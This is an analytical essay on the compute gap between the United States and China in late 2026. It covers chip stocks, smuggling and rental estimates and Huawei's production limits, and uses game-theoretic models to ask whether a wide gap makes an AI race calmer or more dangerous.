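# Compute asymmetry between great powers and the stability of an AI race

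## Compute, arms races and what stability means

Compute is the computing power available for artificial intelligence. How much a country has depends on the number and quality of its specialised chips. Building and running AI models both take very large amounts of compute, so governments increasingly treat it as a strategic resource. In late 2026 the United States has several times as much as China, its nearest rival. The compute gap is the ratio between two states' compute. The leading power is the state with more compute, and the lagging power is the state with less.

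Both governments describe AI as a contest, and commentators often call it an arms race, in which each of two rivals expands or improves its forces because the other does. The comparison is loose because private companies own most American AI chips and use many of them to serve ordinary customers. But it raises an old strategic question of whether two rivals are safer when they are evenly matched or when one is far ahead. The answer depends partly on how AI converts chips into power and partly on what "safer" means.

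### What AI chips do

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. To train a model, chips run huge amounts of text and other data through it, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them, repeating this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total computation used, including experiments before the final run. The largest current models took more than ten billion times as much training compute as the largest models of 2010, according to *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

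Inference means running a finished model. Every answer uses computation, so a country's inference compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Since the autumn of 2024 it has also affected how well they work, because newer models use extra computation to reason before they reply, and some problems can be solved only with long reasoning. Pruet and colleagues propose a statistic called National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality. They would also measure how long a government would need to redirect scattered commercial chips to a national purpose. A large stock spread over many companies might be of little use in a short crisis.

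Training and inference mostly compete for the same hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, training stronger models and safety research. A leading power can therefore shift its compute advantage from one use to another, and an outsider who counts its chips cannot tell which use it has chosen.

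A rival can steal or imitate an AI model without gaining the chips to run it at scale. The model's weights are a file that a spy can steal and anyone who obtains it can copy. A competitor can also get much of the benefit through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that the leading companies cannot yet stop capable state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI systems. If the leader can run ten million copies of a model and the lagging power has a tenth of the inference compute, a perfect theft lets the lagging power run one million. That may be plenty for finding one flaw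 in a rival's software, but it is a serious handicap for a research programme that needs millions of workers.

### Why a lead might last

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its makers train a stronger model, which then helps them more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has concluded from this that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Laboratories need chips both to run AI models that do research and to test the ideas they produce, so a state with more compute can do more research and use the results to pull further ahead.

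How far this goes depends on the strength of the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

- the algorithmic progress that extra research effort buys, which they put at about 1;
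- the capability that algorithmic progress buys, about 6.5 on their scale;
- the extra research effort that a more capable model supplies.

The last number therefore has to reach about 0.15, meaning that a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, about six-tenths of what is needed. They think the figure is rising, and note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can lengthen a lead for as long as the outside inputs keep growing.

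A shortage of compute could also stop the loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the technical work, points out that a large gain in one generation of models need not shorten the wait for the next, because returns may diminish, compute may run short and each improvement may take more resources to check. Sceptics add that new ideas eventually need large test runs, so AI researchers without chips would achieve little. If they are right, a runaway is less likely, but the state with more chips keeps an edge at every step. A runaway is more likely if AI researchers can make up for missing chips, but a compute lead may then protect its owner less, because a lagging power with a stolen model might start a runaway with a modest stock of chips.

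### Race stability and crisis stability

Race stability means that neither side gains by building faster or taking more risk, while crisis stability, an idea from nuclear strategy, means that neither side gains by striking first. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis explains that two states that both prefer peace could still fight because of what the strategist Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first brings a great advantage and war looks likely, a peaceful state may attack simply because it expects to be attacked otherwise.

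A compute gap between two nuclear-armed states can improve one kind of stability by reducing the pressure to hurry, but harm another by making an attack more tempting. If the two have equal compute, a little more spending or a skipped safety test might decide which of them first builds a very powerful system, so both hurry. Neither has much reason to bomb the other's data centres, since it may well win without doing so. If one has ten times the compute, the trailing state can no longer win by hurrying and the leading state has no need to hurry, so the race slows. But if the trailing state believes that its rival's AI will be able to locate its missile submarines within two years, it may be tempted to attack the data centres now, while the submarines still deter retaliation.

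The example depends on the benefits arriving suddenly. Pruet and colleagues work through a similar case, in which one nation leads in AI and another, permanently behind, can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging nation loses by attacking and could bear the harm from waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the lagging nation may see waiting as worse than war.

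### Four ideas from the study of war

The security dilemma is that one state's precautions tend to make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. Data centres pose the same problem, since a cluster that serves office workers can also plan cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that AI is harder to assess than a missile force. Missiles can be counted from outside, whereas much of the progress in AI is in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters.

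A commitment problem exists when a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 per cent chance in five years. A settlement based on today's odds would suit both sides now. In five years, however, the stronger rival could abandon it and demand terms to match its new strength, because no world government exists to stop it. The weakening state may therefore prefer to fight at once. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the same mechanism, driven by large and rapid shifts in power, underlies several apparently different routes to war.

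A preventive attack is made because the attacker expects to be weaker later, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which aims to forestall a strike the attacker thinks is coming soon. Karl Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses "preventive attack" broadly enough to cover missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, with data centres, chip factories, power supplies, researchers and the models themselves as possible targets. During the Cold War, states discouraged pre-emption by building forces that could survive a first strike, which removed the reward for striking early. Such forces do less to discourage preventive attacks, because the attacker fears its rival's growth and may not expect to be attacked at all.

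Decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will ever provide such a lead, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. The political scientist James Fearon strongly supports this objection in the RAND collection, arguing that a disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to all succeed, with no realistic way to rehearse them, while the defender could add decoys, hide weapons or find other means of delivery. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and an incomparably larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade.

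### Does a wide gap calm or frighten?

One view is that a wide gap stabilises a race, because the lagging power sees that it cannot win and eases off, while the leader has time to test its systems and fix problems. Jervis recounts a similar argument from opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who thought the American margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead in developing the weapon would not endanger the country. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a contest between two states over superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), also allows for a frontrunner that pauses from a position of strength. The margin can be a matter of months. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. These numbers are illustrative and chosen to fit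 the scenario, but it is plausible that a leader with more compute has longer to notice cheating and respond.

The opposite view is that a wide gap frightens the lagging power into risk, theft or attack. *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* also includes a laggard that cuts corners to catch up. Patell and Guest warn that rivals who fear an American breakthrough may develop AI recklessly to keep pace or, at the extreme, start a preventive war despite the risk of nuclear escalation. The United States would struggle to reassure them with promises. The consequences that deter it from breaking a promise today may seem minor once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger, and even a well-meaning government may change its mind or lose office once domination comes within reach.

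The two views conflict less than they seem to, since one is mainly about what a lead allows the leader to do and the other about how that lead looks to the state that is behind. Both have weaknesses. A margin of safety gives a leader room for caution, but the leader may not use it. In January 1950, for example, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Fear of a rival's lead also need not end in violence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, let American companies do the pioneering work, steal what it can and rely on putting the technology to better use. An attack on American laboratories would destroy what a state with that plan hoped to copy.

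Jervis offers a way to tell which effect should dominate. The safest arrangement is one in which a state could survive being cheated but could not use its own security to threaten others. When a state becomes secure by being stronger than everyone else, its neighbours become fearful, buy more arms and cooperate less. A compute lead would calm both sides if it gave the leader only protection and time. But the same chips can serve defence and attack, and the lagging power has to guess which use it faces.

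### Size, direction and belief

Arguments about compute gaps often run together how large the gap is, which way it is moving and what each side believes about it.

Ten times the compute does not mean ten times the progress. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a country with ten times the compute would do research roughly three times as fast, not counting what the follower learns from the leader. Theft and distillation can narrow the gap between two countries' best models even while the gap between their chip stocks grows.

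Which power has a motive to act early depends on whether the compute gap is expected to widen or narrow. Suppose the gap is five to one. If both sides expect it to reach twenty to one in three years, the lagging power has reason to strike, steal or bargain now, while it still has some leverage. If both expect it to fall to two to one, the lagging power gains by waiting, and the leader has the preventive motive because it may want to lock in its position before its lead shrinks. A steady gap of twenty to one could be less dangerous than either, because in Powell's analysis bargains break down when power shifts by a large amount quickly.

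Stability also depends on what leaders believe. Jervis observed that they act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever disarm a nuclear power, a government that thinks otherwise might still attack. Mistakes about who controls the technology also matter. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. But Pruet and colleagues note that a government has less reason to escalate if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's advance.

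Kreps concludes that the long, murky approach to very capable AI is the dangerous part, and that faster progress in plain view might be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and states to cut corners. Both would like rivals to see more of each other's work, and compute is among the easier things to see. Large data centres use a lot of power, and only a few firms make the best chips, so governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. Brundage points out that ownership is harder to establish, because one country may control a data centre in another.

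## How large the American compute lead over China is

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 run from about five to one to more than twelve to one. Much of the spread comes from whether analysts count chips by owner, user or location. An American company may own a chip in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company uses. That chip adds to the American total if counted by owner, to the Chinese total if counted by user, and to neither if counted by location.

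Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, down from earlier years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure covers chips that companies in mainland China bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Using the same method, Epoch AI puts the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 per cent.

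*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, finds that the compute installed in the United States is about six times the compute available to Chinese firms from all sources.

### Owned, smuggled and rented chips

Adding smuggled and rented chips to the Chinese total removes most of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch's figures imply that the world had roughly 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five American companies held about 15 million of them. Chinese companies had about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic factories, so the American lead in openly acquired chips was about twelve to one.

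*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI researchers, estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each appeared to handle. The weakest step is estimating the share of smuggling that comes to light. The researchers used a middle value of 25 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

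Rented chips are even harder to count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. This shows only what is possible, and nobody has published a measurement. If rental adds 60 per cent to China's openly acquired stock, it shifts about 700,000 H100-equivalents from the American side to the Chinese side.

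| Chinese compute counted, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1.2 | about 12 to 1 |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) | about 8 to 1 (range 10 to 5) |
| Adding rented chips | 2.6 | between 5 and 6 to 1 |

The last row is close to Rhodium's six to one, but partly by coincidence. Rhodium's ratio is for a later date and counts chips located in the United States, while the table counts chips that five companies own anywhere in the world and omits other large American owners such as SpaceX and CoreWeave.

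The American lead is about seven to one when compute is counted by location. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and Chinese production. Some smuggling can show up in customs records. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

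The six-to-one ratio is the better guide in ordinary times, when a Chinese laboratory can train a model on rented chips as well as its own. In a crisis, the United States could cut off the rented chips within hours, so a Chinese planner would have to assume a ratio of eight to one. Washington has already begun to cut off this access with a rule of 16 November 2026 against renting advanced chips abroad to companies based in China.

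### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they identified the cooling units on and around each building and worked out how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of the four remaining buildings were running.

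Because the photographs do not show which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times as many.

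Huawei's Horinger site gets about half as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet. Electricity supply does not limit the site, since China has power to spare. Its running buildings draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and supplied about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

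The gap between Horinger and the world's largest AI data centre should widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028. It also calculates that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would more than quadruple by early 2028. Other Chinese projects are similar in size to Horinger. DeepSeek plans a site in the same region with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s.

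The fourteen-to-one ratio is a poor guide to the national gap, because China has at least two other sites about as large as Horinger and many smaller ones. It is more useful for comparing capacity for very large training runs, which are easier to manage on one site than across several.

### What limits Chinese production

Epoch AI has also compared Huawei's published chip plans, which run to 2031, with Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia's output of compute would be about 25 times Huawei's, because it would make about four times as many chips and each would do nearly seven times as much arithmetic. That output would also exceed all the AI compute the world owned at the end of 2025. Other American companies supply AI chips too. In the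 third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with memory, which feeds it data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of small silicon dies placed right beside the logic. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, about 240,000 should have Chinese HBM, half (750,000) will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

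The second constraint is the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a given area of silicon. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's logic chips, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the Taiwanese process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch expects the twofold difference to last until 2030.

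Performance per chip depends partly on transistor density. Huawei can compensate for lower density by putting more silicon in each package, but larger packages fail more often in manufacturing, and Nvidia's packages are growing too. On paper, the performance ratio between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's will rise from about 7 to 17.5 in 2027. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would raise density without better chipmaking machines, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, while Nvidia should have one in 2028.

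Epoch's forecast shows how the bottleneck moves. Suppose Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM. The gap in production would then be the ratio of usable memory multiplied by the ratio of compute that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

- in 2026, 73 × 2.7, or about 200 to 1;
- in 2028, 11 × 9, or about 100 to 1.

Nvidia's lead shrinks as China makes more memory and grows as Nvidia's chips improve. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If China smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it supplied itself, that share would rise to only about 11 per cent. With very fast growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still only about a seventh of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

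SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis is counting logic dies and Epoch is counting finished chips, which also need memory. Epoch also takes its figures for CXMT's growth from SemiAnalysis. If SMIC made 20 million dies and Huawei found memory for all of them, the result would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, assuming two dies per chip and half an H100 per chip. That would be a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026 and nearly six times what Epoch expects from Huawei this year, which would greatly improve China's position but not bring parity.

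*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is gloomier about China's prospects. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. For that to be true, Huawei must be starting from less than half a per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch's figure for 2026 is that low only if it excludes every Huawei chip without Chinese HBM. For this year, Epoch's "less than 4 per cent" is better supported because it is based on a chip-by-chip account of where the memory comes from. Epoch's forecasts for 2028 and after are less reliable. They assume that Huawei will return to using HBM in all its chips, although half of them now do without it, and they depend on how quickly CXMT learns to make HBM, which is difficult. Huawei is also only part of the Chinese industry, and Epoch estimates that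 it accounts for about 80 per cent of domestic output.

The gap between what the American and Chinese chip industries produce should stay very wide for the next two years and may narrow towards 2030. The gap in compute available to each country changes less over time, because that compute includes foreign chips. Rhodium projects that this second gap will peak at seven to one in 2027 if Chinese firms can keep renting American chips.

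### Training and inference

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the H100's figure. This measure of arithmetic speed works fairly well for training, which consists largely of huge multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. It works less well for inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again to produce each new piece of an answer, and the arithmetic units are often idle in the meantime. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read each second, is then the useful measure.

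Huawei trails Nvidia by much less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, so the gap in inference is smaller, though still large. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads only twice as much data per second. Since the B300 probably costs about twice as much, the two chips offer roughly equal bandwidth per dollar. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch puts the 2026 gap at 71 to 1 in bandwidth and nearly 200 to 1 in arithmetic, narrowing to 32 to 1 and 100 to 1 by 2028. Including chips with slower or foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output trails Nvidia's by about 18 to 1 in bandwidth and 25 to 1 in arithmetic.

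Software also widens the training gap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Inference is less demanding, so Chinese companies can reserve their scarce Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to serve customers.

There is little evidence on how each country divides its chips among different uses. Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, works backwards from the models Chinese companies train and serve. It estimates that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including about 128,000 for training and research. OpenAI alone had perhaps 870,000 for these purposes in 2025, if about half its fleet went to research and development, as reported figures suggest. The comparison somewhat overstates the American lead, since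 the Chinese number is a minimum and OpenAI's is total capacity. But it makes it plausible that the training gap between the countries' leading laboratories is well above six to one.

The inference gap could also widen as the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, outpaces arithmetic capacity. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch's newer index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest systems probably supplied most of the gain, in which case China missed much of it.

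### Months behind in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip counts. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at three to six months until recently and expects it to grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. The two articles appeared two days apart and may share a source, so neither strongly confirms the other. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium report from August, rates the two sides' AI models as level but judges advanced economies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

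A large lead in compute can be a short lead in time because compute grows so fast. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 15 months ago. If progress depended on compute alone, Chinese models would be about 15 months behind.

Imitation probably accounts for much of the difference between 15 months and six. A follower knows which ideas worked, doesn't have to repeat failed experiments and can distil its rivals' models. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as three American supports for Chinese AI, and argues that Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports the same restrictions. If they are right, Chinese models should fall further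 behind even if China's chip stock keeps growing, so the next year will be a fair test of how much imitation helped.

The two gaps also measure different things, because a test of model quality doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can run. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users to save computing power. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although differences in prices and customers explain part of that. A state six months behind in quality may therefore be much further behind in how much AI labour it can use. Comparisons of released models also miss anything a laboratory keeps for its own use.

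### What each government can know

American compute is fairly easy to estimate from public sources, because the companies publish accounts and OpenAI has disclosed its power use year by year. Epoch's 90 per cent range for OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the upper bound is less than twice the lower. Estimates for China are less certain. The upper bound is more than five times the lower for chips smuggled into the country, and about four times for Horinger, a single site that satellites have observed repeatedly.

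Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute in two ways, one based on the supply of chips and the other, Corvino's, on demand for them. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Corvino assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any time, a figure based on conversations and other people's guesses. At 40 per cent, the estimate would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk considers the result accurate only to within a factor of ten.

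Governments have better sources than these. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, and American officials can require cloud companies to identify their customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes from SemiAnalysis's private data on the chip trade that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is double Epoch's central estimate, though for a date almost a year later. The Chinese government may not have an exact total either, since dozens of private dealers handle smuggled chips and their customers have reason to keep quiet.

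Chinese analysts can estimate American compute from company accounts, but American analysts have to guess at a hidden Chinese stock that could be as large as everything China acquired openly. An American official who relied on ownership figures would think the lead was twelve to one when, measured by the compute Chinese laboratories were using, it was six to one.

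## What formal models say a gap does to each side

A large American lead in compute might make Washington relax or make Beijing desperate. To work out which is more likely, game theorists list the choices open to each state, assign a value to every outcome and look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. Most of these models measure the gap in "capability", an abstract score combining compute with talent, ideas and money. Nobody knows how much capability a six-to-one lead in compute provides, so the numbers below show the direction of an effect better than its size.

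### How a gap affects corner-cutting

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

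The winner gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus the enmity between them, so at enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know exactly how far apart they are. The trailing team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference has to exceed the gap. The leader therefore picks the highest level of safety at which its rival would not find that gamble worthwhile:

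leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity is 1, a gap of 0.3 leads to a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A gap of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20 per cent, and at a gap of 1 the leader takes every precaution. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the gap.

A wide gap makes the leader more cautious here because both sides can see it. But knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster, since rivals who learn that they are close take more risks. Take two teams with enmity 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 23 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. When both are known, there is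 no risk in the 56 per cent of cases where the gap is at least 1, and the risk averages 52 per cent in the rest.

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how reliably the higher score wins. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of victory, so both states stay careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than secrecy, because the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one. In the paper's main example, secrecy becomes safer only when m rises above 6.

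Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it put speed ahead of caution. AI may already resemble the later stage, to the extent that developers can predict what they will gain from more compute.

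Secrecy is also dangerous because the leader may think it is behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They chose this case to illustrate their model, so it shows that secrecy can have this effect but not how often it does. A government that overestimates its rival's hidden chips may likewise give up the caution that its lead would allow.

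In a version of the model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This weakens the case that a compute gap calms the race, since a state with a sixth of its rival's compute can still release a dangerous model.

Hostility can reverse the effect of a gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can act repeatedly. In this model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from risky technology unless it catches up, so a wider gap lowers the risk. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap raises the risk because the laggard may gamble on technology it has not learned to make safe.

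### Racing or pausing

The model in *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* gives each of two states a plain choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It uses these quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is zero when the two states are level.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the more luck decides the race, so it works as the inverse of m.
- P is the leading power's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the constant 2.718.
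- s is the safety level of a state that races. The paper sets it at 0.85, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state has a safety level of 1.
- B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.

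If the lagging power pauses, the leading power will pause too when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

The lagging power's condition is the same, except that P replaces 1 − P, so each state's condition uses its own chance of losing. A state that will probably win anyway gains little from extra speed, so even a modest fear of catastrophe is enough to make it pause.

The table gives the lowest C at which each state prefers to pause, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. A gap of 0.3 is twice the lead that a state could gain by racing while its rival pauses.

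| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power, if its rival pauses | 1.59 | −0.75 |
| Lagging power, if its rival pauses | 1.59 | 3.93 |
| Leading power, if its rival races | 8.86 | −0.06 |
| Lagging power, if its rival races | 8.86 | 17.79 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, so that C is 2. At parity, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. At a gap of 0.3, the leading power pauses and the lagging power races, whatever the other does.

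If the lagging power pauses, racing raises the leading power's chance of winning from 95 to 99 per cent but carries a 15 per cent chance of ruining its victory. If the leading power pauses, racing raises the lagging power's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent.

At parity, the chance of catastrophe is zero if the two states trust each other and 15 per cent if they don't. With the gap, the chance is 2.7 per cent, and only a lagging power that wins can cause a catastrophe. Whether the gap makes the race safer therefore depends on how much the states would have trusted each other at parity.

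Widening the gap further never makes the lagging power stop racing. At a gap of 0.5 it still races, although racing raises its chance of winning only from under 1 per cent to 3 per cent. At that gap, the risk of catastrophe falls below half a per cent. A smaller prize does more to discourage racing. If the loser kept half the value of winning (W = 0.5), the lagging power's threshold at a gap of 0.3 would fall from 3.93 to 1.47, and both states would pause at C = 2. Doubling the uncertainty to σ = 0.2 similarly lowers the threshold to 1.88. Since nobody knows the true value of σ, the claim that a laggard would race at C = 2 is fragile.

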